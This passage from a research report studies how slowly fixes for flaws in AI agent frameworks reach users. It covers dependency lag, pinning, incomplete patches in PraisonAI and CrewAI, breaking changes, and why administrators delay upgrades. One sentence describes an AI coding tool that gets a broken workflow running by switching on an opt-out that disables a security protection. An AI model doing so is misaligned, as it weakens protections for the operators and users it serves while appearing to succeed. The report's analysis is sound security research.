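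The most recent of these studies, *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), traced 832 CVEs in Java packages and measured maintainers' delays separately from those of dependent projects. For about 82% of the CVEs with complete dates, maintainers had released the fix before the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. Yet 85% of the 1,677 dependent-project upgrades that the researchers could date came after disclosure, and the median delay from the fixed release was 86 days.

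Disclosure doesn't seem to have prompted most of these upgrades either. In a sample of 171 proposals and their linked discussions, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most fixes arrived through routine maintenance. A project that updates its packages twice a year will get a security fix on that schedule, even if the advisory is urgent.

The delays across all dependents are probably longer than these figures. The 1,677 dated upgrades cover less than 4% of the 44,450 cases in which Hasan and colleagues found a project exposed to a flaw. Some of the other projects may have upgraded without leaving a usable record, but others may never have upgraded. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) reports an average delay of more than six months, but that figure has a similar bias because it covers only packages that eventually installed a fix.

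Someone who installs a package for the first time can also get an old flaw. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, traced the full dependency chain of 1.08 million npm packages and found a known vulnerability in 21.6% of those chains. They normally checked the default version of each package, which new users get, so new users can be exposed even if they haven't neglected an update. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use, because a project may never run the vulnerable part of a package.

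### What update bots change

Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, watches a project's dependencies and proposes changes to them. Its security updates respond to known vulnerabilities. Its version updates propose new releases in general, whether or not they fix a flaw, and developers turn them on with a configuration file. Hasan and colleagues compared the delay from fixed release to upgrade according to what the project was using at the time:

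| Dependabot use at the time of the upgrade | Upgrades | Median delay | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of Dependabot | 993 | 110.6 days | 53% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 47% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31% |

The feature designed for security is probably associated with the longer delay because it can't act until someone has published the vulnerability, whereas version updates can pick up the fixed release as soon as it exists. Maintainers usually release the fix before disclosure, so a project that follows every release can get it sooner.

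The table doesn't prove that the bot caused the difference, because teams that configure version updates are probably more careful about maintenance in general. The researchers also had to infer the use of security updates from earlier proposals by the bot, and they counted any upgrade from before Dependabot appeared in 2017 as having no bot. But their timing data suggest that the bot helps. In the two most common patterns, which cover 687 upgrades, someone proposed the change a median of 105 and 58 days after disclosure, respectively, and the project accepted it a median of 0 and 6 days later. Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the change, and the bot automates the proposal.

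Developers still have to accept the proposal. In 30 cases, a proposal had already been open for a median of 74 days when the flaw became public, and projects took a median of 45 more days to act. The bot also can't help when a package in the middle of the chain blocks the fix. Dependabot didn't handle flaws in indirect npm dependencies until shortly before GitHub published *Unlocking security updates for transitive dependencies with npm* (2023). GitHub credited the added support with making successful JavaScript security updates 40% more likely. In the Helpdesk example, the improved bot could propose a newer ChatWrapper only after ChatWrapper's maintainers had published a version that accepts the fixed AgentLib.

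### The case for pinning and its cost

Developers have a good security reason to pin dependencies to exact versions. If an attacker takes over a package and publishes a malicious release, projects that accept a range of versions may install it automatically. He and colleagues cite a survey of 17 experts and 134 developers that ranked pinning among the three best safeguards against such attacks relative to cost. They also found that npm projects had been pinning more of their dependencies since about 2020.

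To measure the effect, they took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned. They used npm to calculate what the original and the copy would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023 if nobody had edited either dependency list. On average, the pinned copies contained 2.70 known-vulnerable packages, compared with 2.13 in the originals. The pinned copies also had 47% more outdated direct dependencies.

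Pinning gave little protection against malicious releases. The researchers counted the places in the whole dependency chain where a version range would let in a new release automatically, and pinning reduced the average from 432 to 428. Most of those ranges belong to indirect dependencies, which a project's own pins don't affect.

In large projects, pinning made this exposure worse. If s is the total number of packages, the researchers' statistical model gives the effect of pinning on the logarithm of the number of open ranges (plus one) as

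−0.519 + 0.084 × ln s.

A negative result means fewer open ranges. The result reaches zero at s = e^(0.519 ÷ 0.084), or about 480 packages. He et al. put the turning point at 498, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients, and 26% of the GitHub projects in their data were at least that large. The turning point arises from how npm shares packages. When two dependencies accept overlapping version ranges of the same package, npm can install one copy for both. Pins make such overlaps rarer, so npm installs more copies, each of which may bring in further packages with ranges of their own.

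This reversal is specific to npm. In Python, which many agent frameworks use, an environment normally holds only one version of each package, so pins are more likely to cause conflicts that block installation. The simulation also assumes that nobody updates a pin for a year. A team that pins its packages and accepts the bot's proposals every week would have fewer vulnerable packages than the simulation's pinned copies did.

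He and colleagues recommend that application developers keep a lock file with their code, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. Unlike pins, a lock file also freezes indirect dependencies. It delays fixes only for its own application, whereas a pin in a shared package such as ChatWrapper delays them for every application that depends on it. Maintainers of shared packages therefore have a strong reason to use version ranges and leave the freezing to applications.

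One compromise is to wait a short time before accepting new releases, in the hope that someone will notice a malicious one first. Dependabot has offered this since 2025 under the name "cooldown", and *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate wait from neglect. But if maintainers release a fix before the advisory, Dependabot cannot tell it from a routine release and delays it too. A week's wait is short compared with the 86-day median for Java projects, but attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within 20 hours of the advisory.

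The case for pinning is stronger when software changes without notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard by which AI applications connect to external tools and data. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or network destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless, since they include reworded descriptions. But 4.2% had moved their network address to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't alert existing users when this happens. Kraishan recommends pinning on the user's side. That works for a server the user downloads, but much less well for one that runs on someone else's machine, where the operator can change the code without publishing a new version.

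### When the fix exists only in a new major version

A dependency range such as "^1.2.0" excludes a fix that AgentLib's maintainers publish only in version 2.0.0. A bot can propose the new version, but someone has to check the breaking changes and possibly rewrite code.

Of the 231 npm fixes in Chinthanet and colleagues' sample, 7% first appeared in a major release. One was for connect, a web server framework with a flaw that let attackers knock a server offline. The fix came out in version 2.0.0 after a 53-day wait, and the same release removed a function that existing applications might have used.

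A larger sample in the study covers 970 direct dependents of packages whose fix came in a major version. Of these, 46% moved to the new version and 54% removed the package. When the fix came in a smaller release, about 20% removed the package. Some of the removals probably had nothing to do with the flaw, and the figures leave out dependents that neither upgraded nor removed the package, so they don't show how many stayed vulnerable.

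Developers can end their exposure to a vulnerable package by removing it. If the package is a small utility with several substitutes, removing it may be easier than adapting to a new major version. An agent framework is harder to remove from an application built around it, so developers would more often have to choose between a difficult upgrade and staying on the vulnerable version.

If ChatWrapper lets its users work directly with AgentLib's objects, a breaking change in AgentLib may also break those users' code. ChatWrapper's maintainers would then have to publish their own major version, which Helpdesk's range "^2.0.0" excludes. Each project's maintainers have to finish their update before the projects that depend on it can start theirs.

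Backports avoid much of this, and LangChain's maintainers used one for the "lc" flaw. In npm, packages that depended directly on the fixed one adopted fixes backported to older release lines after a median of 89 days, compared with 164 days for fixes on the newest line. The difference was small by the researchers' statistical measure, and maintainers who backport fixes may already have more attentive users.

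All these figures cover fixes for reported flaws. Hardening is likely to spread more slowly, because it often comes in a major release and because Dependabot doesn't propose security updates without an advisory.

### From package records to running agents

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), which is closer to AI software than the general studies are, found at least one vulnerable package version in 75.8% of the language-model projects that list their dependencies. But that figure covers the packages the models depend on, and none of the studies discussed above measures how quickly applications built on an agent framework adopt that framework's fixes. They could do so faster or slower than the general figures suggest. Developers in a fast-moving field may upgrade often to get new features, or they may pin a framework to one version because its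 frequent releases keep breaking their code.

Download counts don't measure how many systems run a package, though registries publish them and they are easy to compare. Kula and colleagues cite a finding by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing packages, that over 6% of download requests to Maven Central in 2014 were for versions with known vulnerabilities. But an automated test system may request the same package hundreds of times a day without ever serving a user, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand servers. A drop in downloads of a vulnerable version therefore doesn't show that anyone has stopped running it. The data can also be noisy and inconsistent, as He and colleagues warned when they used npm's download counts to weight their results.

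A project's code history is better evidence because it shows when the developers chose a fixed version, but it doesn't show when that version reached a running system. The change has to wait for the project's next release, and operators then have to install it.

Adding the delays measured at each stage gives a rough total for a self-hosted agent application with a flaw in one of its libraries. Going by the Java data, the application's developers would adopt the fixed library after 86 days. If releases come every three months, as in the Python data, the change then waits about 45 days on average for the next one. At the half-life estimated for n8n, half of the operators would have installed that release after another 46 days. The total is 177 days, or nearly six months. It combines figures from three groups of software, so the true number for any one application could be very different. An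 internet scan that starts counting at the application's release would record only the last 46 days.

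## Retests of released fixes: whether the patched version closes the flaw

Internet scans and package records both count an installation as fixed once it runs the version named in the advisory. Testing whether that version stops the attack requires installing it and attacking it. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026), a pilot study published in November by an independent researcher, did this for six flaws in four agent frameworks.

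### Replaying an attack and testing a rule

The simplest retest repeats the reported attack on the patched version. If the attack fails, the maintainers have blocked that route. But a fix should enforce a general rule, for example that an agent's file tool may write only inside its own folder, and a framework may contain several routes to the same operation. Garware therefore distinguishes replaying the attack from testing the rule. To test the rule, a researcher reads the patch, looks for another function that leads to the same operation, and tries to break the rule there.

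An attack can also fail because the test itself is broken. A file tool that crashes on every input will crash on a malicious file name too, and a careless tester would record the flaw as fixed. Garware guards against this with a control, a permitted action of the same kind, such as writing a file inside the allowed folder. If the control succeeds, the verdict is "violation" when the forbidden action takes effect and "no violation observed" when it doesn't. If the control fails, the verdict is "inconclusive", whatever else happened. This cautious rule can hide a real flaw when the control fails for an unrelated reason.

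The forbidden actions were harmless, such as loading a planted file that only leaves a marker. Garware also ran the test program for one framework under 14 conditions, 12 of which included deliberate faults such as a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run. The program returned the expected result each time.

### PraisonAI: one rule and several loading paths

PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of agents, used to automatically load tools from a file called tools.py in the folder where it started. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, anyone who could put such a file there, for example through a shared project, could run their own code on the machine. The maintainers made this loading opt-in, so PraisonAI should ignore the file unless the operator enables it.

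They added the check to two source files. A third file, which handles replacement tools for templates, also loaded tools.py and didn't get the check. With the setting off, Garware got these results:

| PraisonAI version | Path in the original report | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

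A tester who only replayed the original attack would have concluded that version 4.6.31 was fixed. The second path has its own CVE, and OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) also attributes it to a file that the earlier fix missed. Garware was therefore reproducing a known gap. The result confirms that replaying the original attack would have missed the gap, but it doesn't show that the method would have found it unaided.

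OSV lists 4.5.139 as the first fixed version, but Garware unpacked the published packages and found that the relevant file in that version didn't contain the new setting. The setting first appeared in 4.5.140. An operator who upgraded to the version in the advisory got no protection on either path.

The fix in version 4.6.32 was also incomplete. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47398* describes two more places, in a fourth file, where PraisonAI still loaded code without the check. Garware mentions this file and calls the gap unfixed, but didn't test it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists a fix in version 4.6.40 and traces the series of fixes back to an even earlier repair of the automatic loading in 4.5.128. Garware's "No violation observed" at 4.6.32 was therefore correct for the two paths tested, but other paths to the same operation remained open.

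Garware called the loading functions directly instead of attacking a running server. The results show what those functions allow, but not how easily a stranger could reach them over a network.

PraisonAI also weakened another protection by making it optional. One of its commands generates a web server that lets other programs use the agents, and the server required no login by default. Debian's *CVE-2026-47393* records that, despite an earlier advisory about this, developers still had to turn the login on themselves in every version before 4.6.40.

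### CrewAI: a working fix with the wrong version attached

CrewAI's file-writing tool accepted file names that led outside its folder, which let an attacker place files elsewhere on the machine. The CVE record linked to the code change that fixed this but named no fixed release. According to Garware, third-party databases inferred that the flaw affected versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a pre-release, which implied that every later version was safe. But when Garware tested the tool, the stable release 1.11.0 still wrote outside the folder, while 1.11.1 blocked the attempt. Garware didn't test every pre-release in between, so one of them may already have contained the fix.

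The databases may only have repeated the error that Garware blames on them. OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026) reproduces the CVE description, which already gives 1.10.2rc1 as the upper limit of the affected versions, perhaps because that was the newest version the finder checked. A scanner can't distinguish the last version tested from the last version with the flaw, so it would pass 1.11.0 as safe.

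CrewAI's maintainers also had to revisit a separate set of protections. They told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, that current releases fixed all the reported issues. They said they had added central checks on file paths and web addresses, and that users could turn off the path check. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Crewai-Tools package* (2026) later listed a way around an address check of the same name in versions before 1.15.1. The function checked where a link led but returned the link unchanged, so an attacker could supply a link that passed the check and then redirected to an internal system.

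### What the pilot can support

Garware's other four tests covered three flaws in the framework Langroid and one in Agno. In each case the attack worked on the last affected version and failed on the first fixed one. These four tests and the CrewAI test were less demanding than the PraisonAI one, because they varied the malicious input without trying a second path through the code.

Only one of the six cases involved a bypass of an earlier fix, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, because Garware picked flaws that were recent and could be tested offline. Garware had also reported one of the Langroid flaws. Nobody else has reproduced the results, and the file-access tests ran only on Windows.

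The count of incomplete fixes also depends on which rule the tester chooses. Langroid has a trusted mode that puts fewer limits on model-written code. Garware's attack also worked in that mode on two older releases, but Garware didn't count their fixes as incomplete because the fixes available at the time covered only the default mode. A tester who expected the rule to hold in every mode would have counted them.

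### How often fixes fail

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a better starting point for estimating how often fixes fail. It covers 529 vulnerabilities, reported between January 2023 and October 2024, in 75 projects for building and running language models. Only 300 had a fix available. Of those fixes, 24 (8%) were ineffective, and these led to another 34 vulnerabilities. The researchers also looked for side effects of the fixes but give no count.

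Eleven of the 24 ineffective fixes concerned file paths, and six concerned injected commands or code. One of those six was in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, which ran Python code written by a model. The maintainers blocked code with certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, but attackers could get past the filter by writing code without them. Command filters were also inadequate in 10 of 11 open-source agents that the security company Adversa AI surveyed, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

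Wang and colleagues read the code changes and the discussions around them but didn't rerun the attacks. The 8% figure is probably too low, because finding a bypass takes time and the newest fixes had been out for only a few weeks when the study period ended. But most of the reports came from a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software, so these projects may get more scrutiny than most.

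Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did rerun attacks in *x.js*, on a much larger set of JavaScript packages. Of the 906 patches they could test, 94 (about 10%) did not stop the reported attack. For two packages, even the latest release was exploitable, although the advisory listed the flaw as patched. Some of the 94 may be errors in the records. About a third of the advisories named no fixed version, so the researchers had to pick a likely fix from the project's history. But they replayed only the reported attack, so some of the 812 patches that passed may have left a second path open, as PraisonAI's did.

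Qi, Li and Wang (2026) report a much lower figure in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*. Among 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches, they found 641 (2.6%) with an incomplete first fix. They also found 119 cases in which a fix introduced a new bug. Both counts are low partly because the researchers looked only for CVEs with several patches attached. PraisonAI's maintainers published their follow-up fixes under new CVEs, so this kind of search would miss them.

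Many incomplete fixes are soon corrected. Qi and colleagues give the interval between the first and last patch for 518 of them, and it was less than a day in 65% of cases and more than 30 days in only 37 cases. The gaps that take longest to find are often in code similar to the repaired part. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 cases in the Linux kernel, most of which took 50 to 200 days to be discovered, and found that developers had often corrected one module and overlooked a similar one.

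Some incomplete fixes go uncorrected for years. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a 2016 fix that accepted any file whose path began with the name of the permitted folder, "target". Files in a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" therefore passed the check, and the maintainers corrected this only in 2025. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), researchers asked language models to repair known flaws. For one flaw disclosed in 2023, some of the models' patches also protected a second deletion function that nobody had reported. The project's maintainers fixed that function in June 2026.

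### What a version number can hide

An incomplete fix weakens protection even when the operator does everything right. Patch uptake in the opening example was 48%. If 8% of fixes are ineffective, the average protected share across many flaws falls to 0.48 × 0.92, or about 44%. But everyone who installs a given version gets the same code, so for any one flaw the protected share is either about 48% or, against an attacker who knows the path the fix missed, close to zero. Even then, those who upgraded are safe from the original attack, which may be the only one most attackers try.

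A scanner can't flag a flaw that remains after a patch until someone publishes it. OSV published the CVE for PraisonAI's second loading path on 8 May 2026. A scanner would have counted a server running version 4.6.31 as fixed the day before and as vulnerable from then on, though nothing on the server had changed. A chart of patch uptake would make this look like operators falling behind.

Version lists can also miss old releases. *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tried published attacks on Python web software against releases older than any listed as affected in four major vulnerability databases. It confirmed 149 vulnerable releases that none of the databases listed. Replaying the original attack revealed only 22 of these, and the rest required changes to the attack or its set-up. Such gaps arise partly because maintainers usually don't check versions they no longer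 support. An operator who never upgrades may therefore be exposed without being counted as vulnerable.

Incomplete fixes also add to the delay, because operators have to upgrade again. The advisories for PraisonAI's tool loading came out on 14 April, 8 May and 29 May, so an operator who acted on each one would have upgraded three times in 45 days. If PraisonAI's operators upgraded as slowly as n8n's appear to, with a half-life of 46 days, about half of them wouldn't have installed the first fix by the time the third advisory came out. LangChain's users also received a second advisory about unsafe loading of saved objects.

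## Surveys and code comparisons: why maintainers avoid breaking changes and users postpone upgrades

Operators also risk breaking a workflow each time they install a follow-up fix. Researchers, mostly studying Java, have measured how often new releases break the software that uses them. Others have asked maintainers and administrators how they deal with that risk.

### How often an upgrade breaks something

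Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, compared successive versions of about 22,000 Java libraries in a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central. They used a program to find breaking changes, such as a removed function, that would stop an already compiled application from working with the new version. Minor releases contained breaking changes as often as major ones, although semantic versioning allows them only in major releases.

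In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more accurate program, first on the old data and then on data up to 2018. They also estimated how many dependents would break by moving to the next release.

| Release type | Releases with a breaking change: Raemaekers, to 2011 | Ochoa, to 2011 | Ochoa, to 2018 | Dependents that would break, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
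| Major | 36% | 73% | 62% | 12% |
| Minor | 36% | 50% | 38% | 8% |
| Patch-level | 24% | 24% | 15% | 5% |
| Version 0.x | not counted | 39% | 27% | 17% |

For minor and patch-level releases combined, the two teams nearly agree about the older data (29% and 30.5%). The figure for the newer data is 20%, so maintainers seem to have become more careful. The gap between major and minor releases appeared only in the second study, partly because it left out libraries that no outside project used and handled backports better. According to Ochoa and colleagues, the original method could compare version 3.0 with a later fix to the old line, such as 2.4, and count the differences as breaking changes.

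The studies seem to disagree most about the effect on users. Raemaekers and colleagues inserted breaking changes into the old libraries one at a time and recompiled the projects that used them. About 595,000 changes produced 11.1 million errors, and they concluded that the impact was significant. Ochoa and colleagues checked whether each dependent project's code used the part that had changed, and found only 7.9% of dependents would break. Both results can be true because the error total doesn't show how many projects were affected. Removing a single constant caused 52 errors on average. The share of dependents that would break is more useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade. Even those that broke typically had only three to six places to repair.

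A risk of 5% to 8% per package adds up because projects seldom upgrade one package at a time. If a project moves 11 direct dependencies to their next patch-level release, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. (Eleven was the median for npm projects in the study by He and colleagues, so the example mixes two languages.) Developers can therefore remember upgrades as trouble even though most are harmless.

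Waiting makes the eventual upgrade riskier. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies. In one of them, 4.35% of Java package upgrades to the next version broke the software that used the package, compared with 11.58% of upgrades straight to the latest version. About a fifth of the breakages came through indirect dependencies, where the developer may not know which package caused the problem.

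### Why hardening an agent framework probably breaks more

Both Maven studies looked for functions that had been removed or had changed form. Hardening often leaves a function in place but changes what it does, as with LangChain's stricter loading function, so comparing function names and input types would miss the change. Such changes are common. Ochoa and colleagues cite a study by Mostafa and colleagues in which 76.5% of the Java releases examined changed behaviour incompatibly. These changes are hard to notice because the program still starts, and only a test or a user's complaint reveals them. Chen and colleagues add that most dependent projects lack the tests to catch them, and that machine-learning libraries are prone to silent changes in behaviour.

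Most agent frameworks are written in Python or JavaScript, which have no separate compilation step to catch even a missing function before the program runs. *LogicHunter* (2026), which tests agent frameworks for bugs, describes them as conventional software with conventional defects, so the older research is relevant. But it also reports that their interfaces change quickly and their behaviour depends heavily on configuration objects and prompt templates.

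*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that LangChain frequently introduced breaking changes in upgrades, and that conflicts with the data-checking library pydantic made it more fragile. AutoGen users had trouble moving from version 0.2 to 0.4 because the format for defining tools had changed. *SelfHeal* (2026) sorts the repairs that developers made to broken agents, and its LangChain repairs were mainly changes to versions and outdated references. Because it doesn't count the upgrades that went smoothly, it doesn't give a rate to compare with the 7.9% for Java. Still, the Java figure is probably too low for a framework like LangChain.

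AI coding tools can now do much of the rewriting, which reduces the user's work, but checking the result is harder to delegate. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines language models' repairs that fail silently after an interface changes. It cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. When a stricter security default stops a workflow, the quickest fix is often to turn on the opt-out setting. A coding tool judged only by whether the workflow runs would then count as successful, even though it had disabled the protection.

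### Who pays for a change

When a change creates work, maintainers can do much of it themselves or leave it to their users. Bogart, Kästner and colleagues (2021), in *When and How to Make Breaking Changes*, interviewed 28 developers in three software ecosystems, which are communities that share a platform or package registry. They then compared 18 ecosystems using a survey, written policies and package data.

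The three communities in the interviews divide the work of handling breaking changes very differently. Eclipse is a programming environment built from plug-ins and backed by companies such as IBM and SAP. Its rule is never to break existing users' code, so its maintainers keep old code in place. A startup function they deprecated in 2004 was still there in 2020. CRAN, the main archive for the statistics language R, aims to keep the newest versions of all its packages working together, so that researchers can easily install current methods. A maintainer who plans a breaking change must warn the maintainers of affected packages at least two weeks ahead, and they must adapt their packages or risk having them archived. npm's community values ease and speed for developers. Maintainers may make breaking changes if they signal them in the version number, and users may stay on the old version as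 long as they like.

| Ecosystem | Who bears most of the cost | Likely effect on hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | Maintainers, indefinitely | Users can upgrade safely, but risky behaviour is hard to remove |
| CRAN | Maintainers on both sides, within weeks | A removal can spread through the archive quickly |
| npm | Users, whenever they choose to upgrade | Easy to publish and easy to avoid |

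The last column is an inference, because the interviews were about change in general. Python's registry, like npm, lets maintainers publish what they like. But a Python application can usually have only one version of each package, so a user who stays on an old version of a framework for one component usually keeps it for the whole application.

In the larger comparison, all 18 communities valued stability and compatibility but differed more in their other values. Communities that shared a value often pursued it in different ways, and some recommended practices that few developers adopted. A framework's stated commitment to security is therefore weak evidence of how its maintainers will handle a risky default that many users rely on.

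Even without a rule like Eclipse's, 24 of the 28 interviewees said they avoided breaking their users' software when they could. One reason was concern for users. Another was that users respond to a breaking change by asking for help, demanding that it be reversed or moving to another package. One R developer described a change that improves things for 90% of users and makes them worse for 10%. Even if only 1% complain, that can be many people for a popular package.

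Bug fixes could cause the same trouble, because some users had built on the faulty behaviour. One maintainer received complaints about scripts that had stopped working, although their syntax had never been valid. Hardening puts maintainers in a similar position, except that the users who complain may have been using a documented feature. The people it protects have no reason to write in, since they don't know which attack it prevented. A maintainer who relies on feedback will therefore tend to notice the harm of hardening sooner than the harm of leaving it out.

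The interviewees were not working on agent frameworks, and most of the interviews took place around 2015. Maintainers of agent frameworks probably face similar pressure from users. They may differ in how willing they are to resist it, because a young framework competing on new features has often already broken its users' code for other reasons.

### What compatibility costs the maintainer

Keeping an old interface alongside a new one means writing, documenting and testing both. One Eclipse developer recalled a time when almost half of a project's methods were deprecated. Others told Bogart and colleagues that old interfaces made it harder to attract new contributors, who preferred modern ones.

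Testing work grows fastest, because each independent opt-out setting doubles the number of combinations. Five settings give 2⁵ = 32. If the maintainers support two release lines on four versions of Python, there are 32 × 2 × 4 = 256 set-ups, any of which a user may be running. Few projects will test them all. The old code also needs security fixes for as long as it stays, and a patch can miss one of the additional routes to a risky operation, as PraisonAI's maintainers found with their loading paths.

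Maintainers who backport a fix have to adapt and test it again for each older release line. Of the 100 most-starred npm packages, 24 had published at least one release for an older line after starting a newer one. The share is presumably lower among small projects. Eclipse seldom needs such releases because its users can safely take the newest version, so strict compatibility saves some work.

### Why administrators wait

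*Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 102 system administrators in the United States and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 97 regularly installed security updates and 63 regularly installed other kinds, so their reluctance was mainly about non-security updates. But many products ship security fixes and new features in the same update.

Of the 98 people who answered the question, 96 had encountered bad updates: 54 infrequently, 36 every few update cycles and 6 in most cycles. One interviewee had stopped updating production machines (the ones used for the organisation's real work) because updates had become more trouble than they were worth.

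Of the 102 administrators, 83 tested updates first. The most common method, which 43 described, was to update a few machines and wait before moving on to the next group. Thirty had separate test machines, and some used both methods. Waiting between groups could delay the last machines by weeks or months. Administrators often updated production machines last, although these are often the ones that outsiders can reach.

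Downtime also delayed updates. Of the 17 interviewees, 13 updated on a fixed schedule and 12 updated outside working hours. Some needed approval from managers who put it off. One wrote that they would be fired for installing updates before convincing management. Others were required to install updates within 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on severity.

Finding out about updates was another obstacle. Respondents used a median of five kinds of source, from security advisories to online forums, and some interviewees had to pick the relevant notices out of many about products they didn't run. An administrator who misses the right source may never decide whether to install the update.

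When an update caused trouble after installation, the most common response was to uninstall it (48 respondents), and 35 said they went back to a backup or snapshot. Only 15 said they looked for a workaround that kept the update in place. Operators can therefore lose many fixes they had already installed. This is one argument for opt-out settings, which let operators turn off only the new protection and keep the other fixes.

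These counts are rough. Many come from open-ended questions, where a person who doesn't mention a practice may still follow it, and the researchers recruited largely through Reddit and a professional conference. The administrators mostly looked after servers, desktops and laptops. A company that runs n8n on its servers probably handles updates in a similar way, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no test machines and no manager to convince. An agent is also harder to test than a mail server, because the model may behave differently on each run, so one successful trial proves little.

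Administrators who wait to install a patch can avoid faults that early adopters find. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches that had no known problems at release. Administrators then reported faults, and Microsoft issued several corrections and changed its official guidance. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, by Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, examines how administrators use such community reports when deciding about a patch.

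### When waiting is rational for one operator and harmful to others

A simple comparison of expected costs shows where the interests of the operator and of other people part. Suppose an operator can install a fix today or in 30 days. Let p be the chance that installing it today breaks something, p′ the lower chance after 30 days, and B the cost of a break. Let q be the chance of a successful attack during the wait, H the operator's own loss from it, and E the loss to everyone else, such as customers whose emails the agent can read. The work of installing is assumed to be the same either way. Waiting is cheaper for the operator if

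(p − p′) × B > q × H,

but it is cheaper for everyone taken together only if

(p − p′) × B > q × (H + E).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a break costs the operator $20,000 and that waiting to upgrade reduces its chance from 5% to 2%. Waiting then saves the operator an average of 0.03 × $20,000 = $600. If an attack would cost the operator $30,000, waiting pays for the operator as long as the chance of attack is below $600 ÷ $30,000, or 2%. If the attack would also cost other people $120,000, waiting benefits people as a whole only when that chance is below $600 ÷ $150,000, or 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 2%, waiting is sensible for the operator but leaves people as a whole worse off. At 1%, for example, the operator gains an expected $300 and everyone else loses an expected $1,200.

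For an average flaw, the chance is probably below both limits, since VulnCheck's figures suggest that few flaws are attacked within a month, and attackers reach only some of the operators who run the affected software. Waiting a month is then reasonable even when other people's losses are counted, but not for a flaw like the one in Langflow. Hardening that doesn't address a reported flaw is hard to compare with these limits, because nobody can say what q is, and operators may easily treat it as zero.

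Waiting also helps only if someone else upgrades first. If every operator waits for the others' reports, nobody finds the faults and p′ stays at 5%. Early adopters therefore help everyone else, and it would be wasteful for all operators to upgrade on the same day. The order of upgrades matters more, because machines exposed to the internet are the most likely to be attacked and should get fixes for serious flaws early. Yet the administrators in Li and colleagues' study often upgraded those machines last.

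There is some evidence that postponing updates causes harm. *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (2020) cites a correlation between missing updates and infected machines, though organisations that neglect updates may neglect other precautions too.

### Does compatibility make people upgrade sooner?

Maintainers sometimes defend compatibility as a security measure, arguing that if upgrades never break anything, people learn to trust them and install urgent fixes quickly. The administrator who gave up updating production machines fits this argument. So does a study by Mathur and Chetty, cited by Li and colleagues, in which Android users turned off automatic updates after bad experiences. Chen and colleagues conclude from their review that breaking changes in supposedly safe releases lead users to delay upgrades.

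The most direct test found only a weak link between breaking changes and postponed upgrades. Raemaekers and colleagues counted how many releases each project was behind on the libraries it used, and compared this with the number of breaking changes in the newer releases. Across 13,945 observations, the correlation was 0.08 for major versions, 0.14 for minor versions and 0.02 for patch-level versions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Projects fell behind even when the newer releases had no breaking changes, and the researchers suggested that developers may not know in advance whether a release will break anything.

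This test may understate the role of trust. It covered the releases that each project had skipped, but a bad experience with one package may make a developer wary of upgrading others. It also counted breaking changes in parts of a library that the project never used. The projects were themselves published libraries, and most were up to date, so the data did not include operators who had given up on upgrading.

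The faster uptake of backported fixes on npm gives somewhat more support to the idea that compatibility helps. But a compatible release doesn't help developers who don't know they need it, and Kula and colleagues' survey found many of them. Compatibility probably increases uptake a little in general, and a good deal among people who have had problems with an earlier update.

A hardening release that more users install may still protect fewer users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of users install a compatible release in which the new protection is off by default, and that 10% of them turn it on. That protects 8% of all users. If the maintainers turn the protection on by default, perhaps only 50% upgrade, and 70% of those keep it on, which protects 35%. The stricter release protects more users unless fewer than about 11% install it.

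However, the 30% of users who would have accepted only the compatible release now miss the later patches as well, unless the maintainers backport them. Those patches may matter more than the hardening did. Maintainers can avoid much of this conflict by putting the patch in a compatible update and the stricter default in a separate one. Li and colleagues recommend a similar split between security fixes and new features, though they acknowledge that it complicates development. LangChain combined the "lc" patch with breaking changes in one release, so an operator who feared those changes had to put off the patch too.

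## Studies of deprecation warnings, feature flags and staged enforcement

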